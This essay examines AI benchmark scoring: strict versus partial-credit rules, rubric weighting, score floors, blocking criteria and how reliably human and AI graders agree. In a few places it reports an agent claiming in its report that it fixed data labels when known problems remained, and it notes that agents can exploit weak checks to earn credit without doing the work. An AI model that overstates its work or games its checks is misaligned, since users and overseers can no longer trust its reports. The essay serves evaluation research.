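If a proof has ten steps and the seventh doesn't follow from the sixth, counting correct steps gives it 9 out of 10, however serious the gap is. The theorem is still unproved, so the other nine steps don't yet help a reader who needs it. If the gap needs only a routine calculation, a mathematician can fill it in minutes. If the seventh step contains the whole difficulty of the problem, the other nine may be worth very little, and if the step is false, the proof may be impossible to repair.

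A marking scheme written for the specific problem can separate these cases. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) describes schemes that run from 0 to 7, with points for named checkpoints, a list of items that earn nothing and deductions for particular errors. Such a scheme can give most of its points for the hard step. It can also show that a model is improving, since the model may reach the first checkpoint long before it can complete a proof.

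Even all-or-nothing marking of proofs has to allow some omissions. For *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov et al., 2025), 13 judges labelled more than 5,000 AI-written proofs as correct or incorrect. Their guidelines defined which omissions a correct proof could contain, so that marking would not be too strict. Marking only the final answer would have overstated some models' ability. When the researchers required a correct proof as well, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell by 8% and o3's by almost 30%.

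A patch, a set of changes to a program's code, may fail a test because of a serious bug or a fault in the test. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* describes a test that required a warning with an exact wording, which the problem description never mentioned. The developers had settled the wording in a discussion that the AI agent could not see. Almost any reasonable patch would fail that test and so get no credit under strict scoring, but partial credit would still count the other tests it passed.

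Tests can also be too lenient. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, estimates that about 30% of the tasks in a later benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, are broken. Some have tests that reject correct patches, and others have tests that accept incomplete ones. Partial credit reduces the penalty when a faulty test rejects a correct patch, but an incomplete patch that passes every test still gets full marks.

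The share of tests passed is a poor measure of progress on a patch, because these benchmarks test what the program could already do as well as the new feature. With 5 new tests and 195 old ones, an agent that changed nothing would pass 97.5% of the tests.

The harm from one wrong date in an itinerary depends on when somebody notices it. If a draft has the hotel on 14 June instead of 4 June, a traveller who checks it can correct the date in a minute, provided the hotel has rooms. If an agent has already paid for a non-refundable room for the wrong date, the traveller may arrive with nowhere to sleep.

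*TREK* (Qi, Zhang et al., 2026) argues for strict scoring because a traveller has to follow the whole plan. The study tested 15 agents on 533 trips that were possible to plan, and scored each plan on up to nine dimensions, including whether the bookings exist, the travel times are feasible and the total is within budget. The best agent, GPT-5.6, produced a fully correct plan for 46.2% of trips. It satisfied each of eight dimensions on at least 86.7% of the tasks where it applied, and the ninth, the traveller's unstated needs, on 46.3%. Its nine pass rates therefore average at least 82%.

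Whether 46% or 82% describes these plans better depends mostly on how much the unstated needs matter. The benchmark assigns many travellers a persona, such as a disabled traveller or a luxury traveller, and requires particular facilities for each. A missing facility might make a hotel unusable for the disabled traveller but only disappoint the luxury traveller. Strict scoring fails both plans, just as it fails a plan that includes a flight that doesn't exist.

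*LLM-based Personalized Travel Planner* (2026) uses measures from an earlier benchmark, TravelPlanner, that cover both partial credit and all-or-nothing scoring. They include the share of runs that deliver a plan, the share of constraints that the plans meet, and the share of plans that meet every constraint. Common-sense constraints and the user's own requirements, such as a pet-friendly room, have separate scores, so a reader can see which kind of fault is keeping the all-or-nothing score low.

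### High partial scores with serious faults

Park and colleagues tested their strict rule by rescoring the same results with partial credit. They then compared TRUEBench's ranking of models with the rankings from Chatbot Arena, which is based on users' votes, and from GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, which are sets of difficult multiple-choice questions. The table shows the rank correlations.

| Compared with | Strict | Share of criteria met | Share of conversation turns fully correct |
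|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.93 |

Strict scoring agreed best with all three, which Park and colleagues took as support for their view that missing any criterion can spoil a response. Agreement with GPQA Diamond or MMLU-Pro can't show that, because neither test contains incomplete work that a user might repair. The correlations show only that strict scores track something those tests also measure, probably general ability. Close agreement isn't obviously desirable either, because TRUEBench is supposed to measure something that conventional tests miss. Park and colleagues themselves point out that the model Phi-4 ranks 13th on MMLU-Pro but 24th on TRUEBench, and suggest that it may be worse at meeting practical requirements.

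Chatbot Arena is more relevant, because its votes reflect what people want from a response. But only 24 models appeared in both rankings. With so few, a correlation of 0.74 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.5 to 0.9, so the drop to 0.63 could be due to chance.

The comparison also favoured strict scoring because Park and colleagues had built the rubrics for it. When annotators disagreed with the overall verdict on a response, they added missing criteria or removed unnecessary ones to make it match their own. Nobody adjusted the partial scores this way. The comparison may therefore show only that strict scoring works well once the designers have removed inessential criteria.

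*OfficeTown* (Wei, Ying and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. It uses 406 office tasks from simulations of 23 organisations, with criteria that experts rated from critical to optional. On average, GPT-6 Astra met 88.8% of the critical criteria by weight, but it missed at least one critical criterion in 84 of the 404 eligible tasks (21%).

All the critical weight Astra lost must come from those 84 tasks, so on average it lost more than half of the critical weight in each. Some of those tasks may have had only one or two critical criteria. Even so, Astra met every critical criterion in about four tasks out of five and did badly on the rest, so 88.8% isn't typical of either group.

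Astra failed about 104 tasks under strict scoring. If every critical criterion counts towards a pass, about four in five of those failures involved something critical. Few of its zeros can therefore have come from trivial omissions, though people usually criticize strict scoring for penalizing those.

The choice of score also affects which agent a buyer would prefer. GPT-5.6 Terra had a higher weighted proportional score than Claude Opus 5.5 (76.1 to 67.5), but Opus passed more tasks (50.7% to 39.4%) and missed critical criteria on fewer of them (41% to 53%). The critical-miss rates leave out runs that produced no verdicts, which could make either agent look better than it is. Still, a buyer who went by the weighted score would probably choose the agent that misses critical criteria more often.

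Good work along the way also doesn't guarantee a correct result. *Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology* (Diks, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) gave agents raw measurements of tissue and asked for a scientific conclusion, such as which gene programs are active in the parts of a tumour most closely related to its metastases. A program checked the final answer, and four AI judges separately used a rubric to score the analysis, including whether the agent chose the right comparison and avoided known traps.

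Only 47 of 792 runs (5.9%) reached the correct answer. Among the tenth of runs with the highest rubric scores, 34.2% did. That is nearly six times the overall rate, and this group contained more than half of all the successes, so the rubric score was useful for finding promising runs. But about two-thirds of the group reached a wrong answer, and a lab that relied on the rubric to certify results would often have accepted a false conclusion.

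The rubric was used to grade the process, while the program checked only the final answer, so this is not a comparison of two rules applied to the same verdicts. The program's check may also have been too strict because, as Diks and colleagues acknowledge, the same data can support valid conclusions that the answer key doesn't include. They kept the final-answer check as the benchmark score and used the rubric to diagnose failures.

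### What an empty answer earns

In GDP.xlsx, the spreadsheet benchmark with the data-dictionary task, an empty answer meets 263 of the 791 criteria pooled across all 70 tasks, or about a third. Garre and colleagues count 138 of these that forbid a particular error, 124 that are conditional and one that only permits a statement. Under one conditional criterion in a task about rents, an answer that includes any correct tenancies must describe each one correctly. A blank answer passes because it includes no tenancies. An answer that finds a tenancy but describes it wrongly fails, so on that criterion, attempting the work can only lower the score.

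Strict scoring avoids the problem because every rubric in the benchmark also has at least one criterion that a blank page fails. For partial credit, designers can subtract the score floor *f* from the score *s* and rescale the result:

Adjusted score = (*s* − *f*) / (1 − *f*)

With a floor of 33%, a model that meets 60% of the pooled criteria has an adjusted score of 40%. Calculating the floor separately for each task is better because it varies. For example, an empty answer would meet none of the criteria in the data-dictionary rubric. Scorers could instead count a conditional criterion only when its condition applies, but this can make an answer that attempts very little look precise.

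A useful floor is the best score that a task's designers can get without doing the work, which may be higher than the score for an empty answer. *Who Grades the Graders?* (Shi, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a study of automatic grading at the data company Scale AI, reports that weak checks can let an agent submit a blank template, or the original file unedited, and still score over 80%. In another task, the rubric rewarded the same figures in a spreadsheet, a report and a slide deck, so one right answer earned credit several times.

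Shi and colleagues also tested how much a fatal error would lower the score. In each of 38 tasks, they changed the most important number in the finished document, the kind of mistake that would make it worthless to a client. None of the 38 automatic graders failed the altered document. Twenty-five missed the error and gave full marks, which no scoring rule could have corrected. The other 13 caught the error but averaged it with everything else, so the score fell by between 0.4% and 10.7%. Strict scoring would have failed those 13 documents.

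Giving the most important criteria more weight would help if designers chose the weights well. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) compared the weights in expert-written rubrics with a panel's votes on which criteria were essential. In 10 of 48 rubrics, less essential criteria tended to carry more weight. The panel was five expert personas simulated by GPT-5.5, so real professionals might vote differently. When a rubric has few criteria, a weak tendency of this kind can also arise by chance.

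A second measure from the same study shows why even sensible weights may not be enough. It gives the share of the score that an answer can keep after failing one essential criterion and meeting all the others. If all the weights are positive, the worst case is

1 − *w*/*W*

where *w* is the smallest weight on any essential criterion and *W* is the sum of all the weights. In a rubric whose weights add up to 50, an answer that fails an essential criterion with a weight of 2 still scores 96%. To bring that down to 50%, this one criterion would need as much weight as all the others put together, and a rubric can't do that for several criteria at once.

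### When a pass is not finished work

Strict scoring guarantees only that an answer meets the listed criteria, which may leave out much of what the user needs. METR's *Research Update* of August 2025 tested this with 18 real software tasks from two large open-source projects. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed all the tests written by the project's developers in 38% of its attempts. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the agent's patches by hand and found that none was ready to merge.

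Four of those 15 patches passed the tests. One of the four had a fault in its core function, three had inadequate documentation, and all four lacked proper tests of their own. All 15 patches had at least three of the five kinds of problem that the reviewers looked for. This is a small sample of one older model's work, and both projects have high standards, but it shows that a patch can pass every automatic test and still need a lot of work.

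The repair times support partial credit. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix a patch that had passed the tests and 42 minutes across all 15 patches, which implies about 48 minutes for a patch that had failed. The original developers took 1.3 hours per task on average, so even a failed patch might have saved some time.

These are rough guesses by people who hadn't written the original code, and they may leave out the time needed to read and understand the agent's work. In an earlier METR trial, open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI.

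A larger study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), had similar results. Four maintainers from three open-source projects reviewed 296 patches written by AI models from mid-2024 to late 2025. Most of the patches had passed the automatic tests. After METR adjusted for the maintainers' inconsistency, about half of the patches that had passed were still not good enough to merge. The agents had only one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their patches after review, so the result doesn't show that the models were incapable of better work.

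The maintainers' verdicts also show why strict human judgements need careful interpretation. METR included human-written patches that the projects had already merged, without telling the maintainers which ones they were. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these patches but rated them about 90% complete on average, so many of the rejected ones must have been close to acceptable.

The study also shows how a pass rate can hide progress. The share of patches that maintainers would merge barely rose between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus. But many of the newer model's patches failed only because of poor code quality, while more of the older model's patches had failed the automatic tests.

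### Letting only some criteria block a pass

The evidence so far supports being strict about a few requirements and giving graded credit for the others. *sudo L7*, the coding benchmark from November 2026, has 1,287 criteria, but only the 69 "crux" and 305 "critical" ones can block a pass. A crux criterion is the point of the task, and the work fails if it misses a critical one. The grader can mark a criterion as partly met, but for these two kinds that counts as a miss.

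Counting only blocking criteria toward a pass makes the result depend much less on the length of the rubric. A task has about six blocking criteria on average, compared with about 20 criteria if everything except extra credit counted. If an agent had an independent 95% chance of meeting each criterion, it would pass about 73% of tasks with six criteria and 36% of tasks with 20.

More than half of the blocking criteria test something other than whether the code works. In one task, the user wanted trustworthy fraud labels in a dataset. Claude Opus 5.5 repaired more of the problem than Claude Sonnet 5.5, but it opened its report by saying it had fixed the labelling when known problems remained, so it failed. Sonnet described the one bug it had fixed and explained what it could not fix without the data. A proportional score might well have favoured Opus, but a user who believed its report could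 have trained a model on bad labels.

The rule has its own weakness, because an agent could in principle miss all the "major" criteria in a task and still pass. The benchmark has 632 of these, defined as criteria whose failure may ruin the work. Designers could allow a limited number of major misses, but they would then have to justify the limit. Researchers can rescore the same attempts under a different rule, since the benchmark stores each verdict and the grader doesn't see the severity labels.

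OfficeTown's figures allow a rough comparison between strict scoring and a rule under which only critical criteria block a pass.

| Model | Every required criterion met | No critical criterion missed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 74% | 79% |
| Grok-4.7 | 58% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 51% | 59% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 39% | 47% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 14% | 22% |

The less demanding rule raises the scores by roughly 5 to 8 points and doesn't change the order of the five models. The real differences may be somewhat smaller, because the second column leaves out tasks without verdicts. Strict scoring therefore wasn't very sensitive to the less important criteria on this benchmark.

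A blocking rule still needs a second score to distinguish failed attempts from one another. Shi and colleagues recommend strict checks on the core facts and separate credit for the other items. They object to using a single pass-or-fail check for long tasks, such as one in which an agent must find an approval letter among decoys and compile a checklist from ten files. A leading model scored 0 on that task and two weaker models scored 1. The leading model may have made a serious mistake, or the grading may have been wrong, but the scores alone don't show which.

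Combining the two scores into one number, as the convex marking of Vietnam's school-leaving examination does, makes it harder to tell a complete answer from several partial ones. Publishing both scores separately avoids this problem.

### Which rule for which purpose

Researchers developing a model need to detect small improvements and find out where they came from. Partial credit suits them best, with the floor removed and separate scores for different kinds of criterion. In the biology benchmark, 94% of runs with a full set of rubric scores scored above zero, compared with the 6% that passed the final check. The difference matters even more in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from the rewards its attempts receive. If every attempt earns zero, the rewards don't distinguish better attempts from worse ones. But training also encourages a model to exploit any credit it can earn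 without doing the work, so the rewards need blocking checks too.

For deployment, the best measure depends on whether a person will check the work. If an agent acts unattended, for example when it books a trip or sends an invoice, the most useful figure is the share of runs with no critical fault. If a person reviews everything, the time saved is more informative than either a partial-credit or an all-or-nothing score.

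For example, suppose a job takes a person an hour, and an agent succeeds in half of its attempts. If checking takes 10 minutes and repairing a failed attempt takes 30, the person spends an average of 10 + ½ × 30 = 25 minutes per job. If failed attempts can't be repaired and the person has to start again, the average rises to 40 minutes. If they can be repaired but checking takes 40 minutes, the average is 55 minutes, and the agent saves only 5. The strict score is 50% in every case. A proportional score wouldn't measure checking time either, so a company would have to measure checking and repair times on its own work.

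One problem for risk assessors is judging whether a model could help someone do serious harm, such as breaking into a computer network. An all-or-nothing score can be falsely reassuring, because a skilled person may be able to supply the one step that the model got wrong. Assessors should look at partial progress and near misses, and test whether people can complete the task with the model's help. OpenAI uses capability evaluations in its safety decisions and warns that flawed ones can misrepresent the case that a model is safe.

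The other problem is whether an agent will cause harm by accident during ordinary work, which a high average score doesn't rule out. In one sudo L7 task, the user asks the agent to correct a typo in a configuration file, but deploying the change could replace a load balancer, the component that distributes traffic between servers. An agent that corrects the typo without mentioning the danger has done everything the user asked. The assessor needs to know how often an agent misses such hazards, and should not let good marks for the rest of the work offset those misses.

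## How well graders agree, and what their errors do to each score

Every scoring rule relies on graders' verdicts, and graders make mistakes. Two people who mark the same answer against the same rubric often disagree, and an AI judge may change its verdict when it marks the answer again. The effect of a wrong verdict depends on the scoring rule. On a task with 20 equally weighted criteria, one wrong verdict changes a proportional score by 5 points out of 100, but it can change an all-or-nothing score by the full 100.

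### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is *raw agreement*, the share of verdicts on which two graders match. It can be high just because both graders think nearly all the criteria are met. If each marks nearly all of the same 100 criteria as met, they will match on most of them even if they disagree about which ones are unmet.

| | Second grader: met | Second grader: failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
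| First grader: met | 92 | 3 | 95 |
| First grader: failed | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Total | 95 | 5 | 100 |

They agree on 94 criteria. But each marked 95% of the criteria as met, so if they had assigned those verdicts at random, they would still have agreed on 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

kappa = (raw agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Here it is 0.035/0.095, or 0.37. If each grader had failed half of the criteria and they had still disagreed on six, kappa would have been 0.88. The low kappa reflects a real problem for strict scoring, where a single failure decides the score. Of the eight criteria that at least one grader failed, both graders failed only two.

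*JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) provides a more extreme example. It adapted 79 health consultations from HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of medical answers, to Japanese practice. Two physicians then rated each consultation's criteria as fine or in need of a change. Their raw agreement was 93.7%, but both approved 955 of the 1,020 criteria, so they gave the same rating to only one of the other 65. Their kappa was therefore about zero, unless they often objected to the same criterion but rated the problem differently.

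Many AI benchmarks report *macro-F1* instead. F1 combines precision and recall for one kind of verdict, and macro-F1 averages the two F1 scores for "met" and "failed". In the table above, F1 is 0.97 for "met" and 0.40 for "failed", which gives a macro-F1 of 0.68. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese medical answers, uses macro-F1 because it counts both verdicts equally, however rare one of them is.

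For scores with several levels, *weighted kappa* counts close scores as partial agreement. With linear weights on a five-point scale, graders one point apart get three-quarters of the credit for agreeing, and graders four points apart get none. Jacob Cohen used the words "partial credit" in the title of his 1968 paper on weighted kappa.

The *intraclass correlation* is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers rather than from the graders or chance. If the answers account for a variance of 6 and everything else for 4, it is 0.6. Like kappa, it can be low just because the answers hardly differ. In *A French OSCE Dialogue Dataset and Controllable Virtual Patient System* (2026), pairs of people rated 12 practice consultations for naturalness, fluency and coherence, and the correlations for these three qualities were between −0.13 and 0.13. An AI judge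 and human evaluators agreed better on the clinical checklist for 67 dialogues, with a correlation of 0.41, or 0.85 for the stations that involved only a patient and no documents. The two results compare different pairs of graders, so they don't prove that using a checklist caused the higher agreement.

### From a wrong verdict to a wrong score

Suppose a grader wrongly fails 2% of the criteria that an answer meets, and these errors are independent. On a task with 20 criteria, a perfect answer gets an average proportional score of 98%, but its chance of a strict pass is 0.98^20, or 67%. No model can be expected to score above 67% on a benchmark of such tasks under strict scoring.

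Graders also sometimes pass criteria that an answer fails. Under strict scoring, this matters most for an answer with a single fault, because one false pass is enough to hide it. The table is for a hypothetical grader that wrongly fails 2% of met criteria and wrongly passes 10% of unmet ones. Each cell shows the correct score, then the average score the grader would give.

| Rule | All 20 criteria met | 19 met | 15 met |
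|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 100% → 67% | 0% → 7% | 0% → 0% |
| Threshold, one miss allowed | 100% → 94% | 100% → 71% | 0% → 0% |
| Convex (average of strict and proportional) | 100% → 82% | 48% → 50% | 38% → 38% |
| Proportional | 100% → 98% | 95% → 94% | 75% → 76% |

The proportional score is never off by more than two points. Allowing one miss means that a single grading error can't fail a perfect answer. An answer with one fault should also always pass under this rule, but it passes only 71% of the time. With any cutoff, grading errors will put some nearby answers on the wrong side.

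If *a* is the rate of false fails and *b* the rate of false passes, a model with a per-criterion rate of *p* will appear to have a rate of

*q* = *b* + *p* × (1 − *a* − *b*)

The expected proportional score is *q*, and the expected strict score is *q*^*K* if the criteria and errors are independent. If the grader makes errors at the same rates for all models, those errors shrink the gap between any two models' proportional scores by the same factor, 0.88 in this example, and don't change the models' order.

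False fails and false passes can cancel out in a strict score. Suppose that 100 answers are each graded on 20 criteria, and that 20 answers are perfect, 30 have one fault and 50 have many. If the grader wrongly fails 2% of the criteria that are met and wrongly passes 30% of those that aren't, the strict score would be 19.5%, close to the correct 20%, but nearly a third of the answers that passed would be faulty. Comparing average scores can't rule this out, so a benchmark's designers have to compare individual verdicts.

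Grading errors may also cluster, for example when a judge misreads one passage that several criteria refer to. Like a model's own failures, false fails lower the strict score less when they cluster than when they are scattered.

If a judge's errors are independent, taking the majority of three verdicts per criterion cuts a 2% error rate to about 0.12% and raises the perfect answer's chance of a strict pass from 67% to 98%. But a judge tends to repeat its own mistakes, so its verdicts are not fully independent. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested repeated verdicts from the same model on 80 chatbot conversations. Combining the verdicts raised the accuracy of Gemini 3 Flash by at most 1.1 percentage points and lowered that of GPT-5.4 nano by 2 to 4 points. They ran each setup only once, so some of these differences may be noise.

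### When the grader changes between models

If a benchmark gets a better grader between two model releases, the strict trend will partly measure the improvement in grading. Suppose a new model raises the per-criterion rate from 97% to 98% on tasks with 20 criteria, while the grader's false-fail rate drops from 2% to 0.5%. If we ignore false passes, the strict score rises from 36% to 60%. It would have reached only 45% with the old grader, so about two-thirds of the increase comes from the change in grader. The proportional score rises by less than three points in total. Regrading the old model's answers with the new grader avoids this problem.

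Changing the judge can also change proportional scores a lot. Rao and Callison-Burch used two AI judges to apply 931 yes-or-no criteria to reports from three research agents. The table includes the scores from the benchmark's original judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Agent | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | 70.3% | 62.0% | 77.1% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 69.3% | 69.2% | 81.0% |
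| Grok 3 DeepSearch | 44.1% | 57.9% | 61.8% |

The two newer judges agreed on 78.5% of verdicts, with a kappa of 0.53. Their scores differed by 15 points for OpenAI's agent but only 4 for Grok. Random slips would mostly average out over hundreds of criteria, so they can't explain such a difference. One judge was more lenient than the other, by an amount that depended on the agent. The original judge scored OpenAI's agent slightly higher than Gemini's, while both newer judges reversed the order.

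*PaperBench* (2025), which tests whether agents can reproduce machine-learning papers, used hand-graded attempts at five papers to evaluate five AI judges. The F1 score was 0.59 for GPT-4o mini, 0.73 for GPT-4o, 0.78 for o1-mini, 0.83 for o3-mini and 0.84 for o1, compared with 0.49 for random guessing. *PaperBench* uses o3-mini because it cost $66 per paper, while o1 cost $830. Its developers expected the benchmark's scores to become more reliable as judges improved, but a score from a new judge won't be directly comparable with one from o3-mini.

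All-or-nothing scoring would not work on PaperBench, whose rubrics contain 8,316 requirements for 20 papers. The o3-mini judge was right 83% of the time, so it would almost certainly mark at least one requirement as unmet in a perfect reproduction, and that one error would fail the whole reproduction.

The judge's error rate also can't have been the same for every set of attempts. If it had wrongly passed 17% of unmet requirements throughout, an agent that did nothing would have scored about 17%. The weakest agent in the main experiment scored 2.6%, so false passes must have been much rarer there, probably because missing work is easier to judge than work that is nearly right. The judge may therefore make more mistakes as agents improve and produce more borderline work.

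### People and AI judges on agents' work

Huang and colleagues ran two annotator studies for EverydayBench. In the first, two people checked whether web pages supported 90 claims that agents had made, labeling each "matched", "partial match" or "not matched". The sample had equal numbers of each label. The annotators' weighted kappa was 0.810 with each other and averaged 0.709 with the AI judge, so the judge was somewhat less reliable than a second person.

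In the second study, two annotators used a 1-to-5 scale to score 72 parts of deliverables from 16 tasks. Their weighted kappa was 0.642 with each other and averaged 0.628 with the judge. Replacing one annotator with the judge would therefore have made almost no difference to agreement, but matching the annotators' agreement is a modest standard. A one-point disagreement lowers weighted kappa only slightly, yet it can change whether a run reaches the benchmark's 85% cutoff.

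The sample was also small. In a parallel comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, the annotators agreed with each other less (a kappa of 0.570) than they did with the judge. The annotators also saw the same automatic check results as the judge, so an error in those checks could have misled both the annotators and the judge without causing any disagreement.

Planting errors avoids this problem because the correct verdict is known. Huang and colleagues altered 472 claims or citations, for example by changing a price or citing a different page, and their judge missed 44 of them (9.3%). It caught 97% of the citations to an unrelated site but only 86% of the altered values. It also marked down 14 of 120 unaltered claims (11.7%). If those claims were all sound and the judge's errors were independent, a report with 20 sound claims would have none marked down only about 8% of the time. EverydayBench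 gives the findings to the judge as evidence, so no single finding can fail a task by itself.

Two scorers can agree closely on average and still disagree about many individual runs. Chandratre, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Morpheus.AI*, had agents build simulations of living tissue from 15 published studies, with three to ten yes-or-no criteria for each study. Three of the researchers scored 225 runs by hand and compared their scores with an AI scorer's. The correlation was 0.93, and the AI scorer's average was only 0.012 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. But the two scores were identical in just 139 runs (62%). In the other 86, they differed by about 0.15 on average, roughly the weight of one criterion.

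If every study had five criteria, the median, and disagreements were independent, 62% exact agreement would correspond to about 91% agreement on each criterion. That is good enough to compare setups by their average proportional scores, as Chandratre and colleagues did, but would be much less satisfactory for deciding which runs met every criterion.

### Disagreement between physicians

HealthBench offers far more data on how experts disagree. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 verdicts from 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, each pairing one AI response with one criterion. Usually two physicians judged each case, and they disagreed on 22.5% of cases. They marked criteria as met 77% of the time, so chance alone would produce about 65% agreement, which puts kappa a little under 0.4.

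With these figures, when one physician marks a criterion as met, a second does so about 85% of the time. If a strict score required an answer to meet ten criteria, and disagreements were independent, a second physician would pass only about 21% of the answers the first passed. The real figure would probably be higher. Physicians disagreed most about borderline answers and mostly agreed about clearly good ones, and an answer that passes ten criteria is likely to be good.

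Little of the disagreement came from some physicians being stricter than others. Differences between physicians accounted for 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and differences between criteria for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of the seven most unusual physicians, the disagreement rate fell by only 0.06 percentage points. Adjusting for strict and lenient graders would therefore do little to reduce disagreement.

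The odds that graders disagreed were about 2.5 times as high when a conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded as when it was clear. They were no higher when the medical question itself had no settled answer. Benchmark designers can add missing context, but this would remove only a small part of the disagreement, because missing context explained about 3% of the variation.

AI judges agree with physicians about as often as physicians agree with one another. Borgohain and Mariathas report that agreement ranged from 55% to 75% in both comparisons, and that HealthBench's judge, GPT-4.1, had a macro-F1 of 0.709. This supports using the judge as a cheaper substitute for one physician. It doesn't show that the judge's verdicts are correct, because there is no settled set of correct verdicts to compare them with.

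Hisada and colleagues found similar disagreement in Japan, where pairs of physicians agreed on 75.6% of 911 verdicts about AI responses, with a kappa of 0.51. When an AI judge graded the same responses again, 7.3% of its verdicts changed. At that rate, if changes were independent, all 13 verdicts on a typical case would stay the same only 37% of the time. Adapting criteria to Japanese practice changed 17.7% of the verdicts on those criteria but moved the models' average scores by only 0.027.

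### Does splitting the work make grading more reliable?

Many benchmark designers divide a task into yes-or-no criteria because they expect narrow questions to be easier to grade consistently. PaperBench, for example, divides its requirements finely enough that an expert could check each one in under 15 minutes.

A strict score can become less reliable even when graders agree better on each criterion. Suppose a grader wrongly fails 4% of good answers on one broad criterion. If the designers split it into four narrower ones and the error rate on each falls to 1.5%, the chance of at least one false fail is 1 − 0.985^4, or about 6%, up from 4%. The error rate on each part would have to fall to about 1% to keep the strict score as reliable as before. A proportional score benefits from any reduction in the error rate and averages over more verdicts.

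Teachers face a similar choice when they mark essays. They can use a *holistic* rubric and give one overall mark, or use an *analytic* rubric and give separate marks for qualities such as argument, structure and grammar. Rao and Callison-Burch recommend analytic rubrics partly because they reduce the halo effect, in which a good impression of one quality raises the marks for the others. Separate marks also show which criteria graders can't apply consistently.

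Separate criteria can still be hard to judge. Rao and Callison-Burch had Gemini 3 Flash mark students' written answers to university chemistry questions, each against a list of six to eight yes-or-no criteria. It matched the human graders on 78.0% of 819 verdicts, or 80.7% after seeing five marked examples. An older, smaller model that other researchers had trained for this task reached 86.8%. If errors were independent, a judge with 80.7% accuracy would get every verdict right on only 22% of answers with seven criteria.

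*CQA-Eval* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025) directly tested the effect of splitting answers into sentences. Six physicians rated 300 answers that GPT-4, Llama 3.1 or other physicians had written to patients' questions, with three physicians judging each answer. They rated some answers as a whole and others one sentence at a time, with up to six sentences per answer. The table gives their agreement as a version of kappa. The ranges reflect two ways of combining the sentence ratings.

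| Quality | Whole answer | Sentence by sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Medically correct | 0.74 | 0.88–0.90 |
| Relevant to the question | 0.71 | 0.29–0.32 |
| Communicates risks | 0.24 | 0.27–0.43 |

Splitting answers into sentences raised agreement on correctness but greatly lowered it on relevance. Bologna and colleagues suggest that a physician can check a single factual sentence against medical knowledge, but needs the whole answer to judge its relevance. Omissions pose a similar problem, because a grader has to read the whole answer to know that a warning is missing.

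The figures for correctness may make both methods look better than they are. Bologna and colleagues used Randolph's kappa, which treats each verdict as equally likely by chance, so high values would be easy to reach if most sentences were correct. For the 100-criterion table at the start of this section, Randolph's kappa is 0.88, while Cohen's kappa is 0.37.

One of the two ways of combining ratings was all-or-nothing, since a single incorrect sentence made the whole answer incorrect. Agreement was still at least 0.88, so strict scoring doesn't always make graders less consistent. Consistency is easier to maintain if graders rarely disagree or if their disagreements are concentrated in a few answers. Rating individual sentences took the physicians longer, however, at 460 seconds per answer compared with 239 for rating the whole answer.

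Yes-or-no checklists also make AI judges more consistent with one another. *CheckEval* (Lee et al., 2025) reports that a checklist raised average agreement among 12 AI judges by 0.45. EverydayBench's judge also varied less when it graded the same work five times. Its scores had an average standard deviation of 1.4 points with the full system of checks and separate parts, compared with 4.5 points when it gave one overall score. But judges that agree with one another, or give similar scores each time, can still be wrong.

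The same issue arises with image generators, because a prompt such as "a brown dog to the left of a red car" has several requirements. TIFA and the Davidsonian Scene Graph, two scoring methods from 2023, turn a prompt into questions that a vision model answers about the image. GenEval, also from 2023, uses an object detector and passes an image only if every object, colour, number and position it checks is right.

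The Davidsonian Scene Graph also records which questions depend on others, since asking whether the dog is brown makes no sense if there is no dog. These dependencies can magnify a grading error. The example prompt gives five questions: whether there is a dog, whether there is a car, whether each has the right colour, and whether the dog is on the left. If the vision model misses the dog and the dependent questions count as failed, a perfect image loses three of its five points. Without the dependencies it might lose only one, though its strict score would be zero either way.

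### Two levels or three

Rubric designers also choose how many levels each criterion should have. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared two levels with three on 303 long reports by research agents. Nine experts and three AI judges marked criteria as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. The judges' macro-F1 against the experts was 0.53–0.57. When the researchers counted "partially satisfied" as not satisfied, the score rose to 0.72–0.76. They concluded that partial credit adds ambiguity without better distinguishing between reports.

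The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the two-level verdicts came from merging two of the three levels. Merging levels can never reduce raw agreement, since it can't create new disagreements. Guessing also does better with fewer levels. If every verdict were equally common, random guessing would give a macro-F1 of about 0.33 with three levels and 0.50 with two. The judges beat those baselines by 0.19–0.23 with three levels and 0.22–0.26 with two, a much smaller gap than the one between the raw scores. A proper test would need some graders to give yes-or-no verdicts from the start.

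Adding short examples to the criteria raised the two-level macro-F1 by 0.01–0.03, but having an AI model expand the criteria lowered it by about 0.2. The three agents ranked in the same order whether grading used two levels or three.

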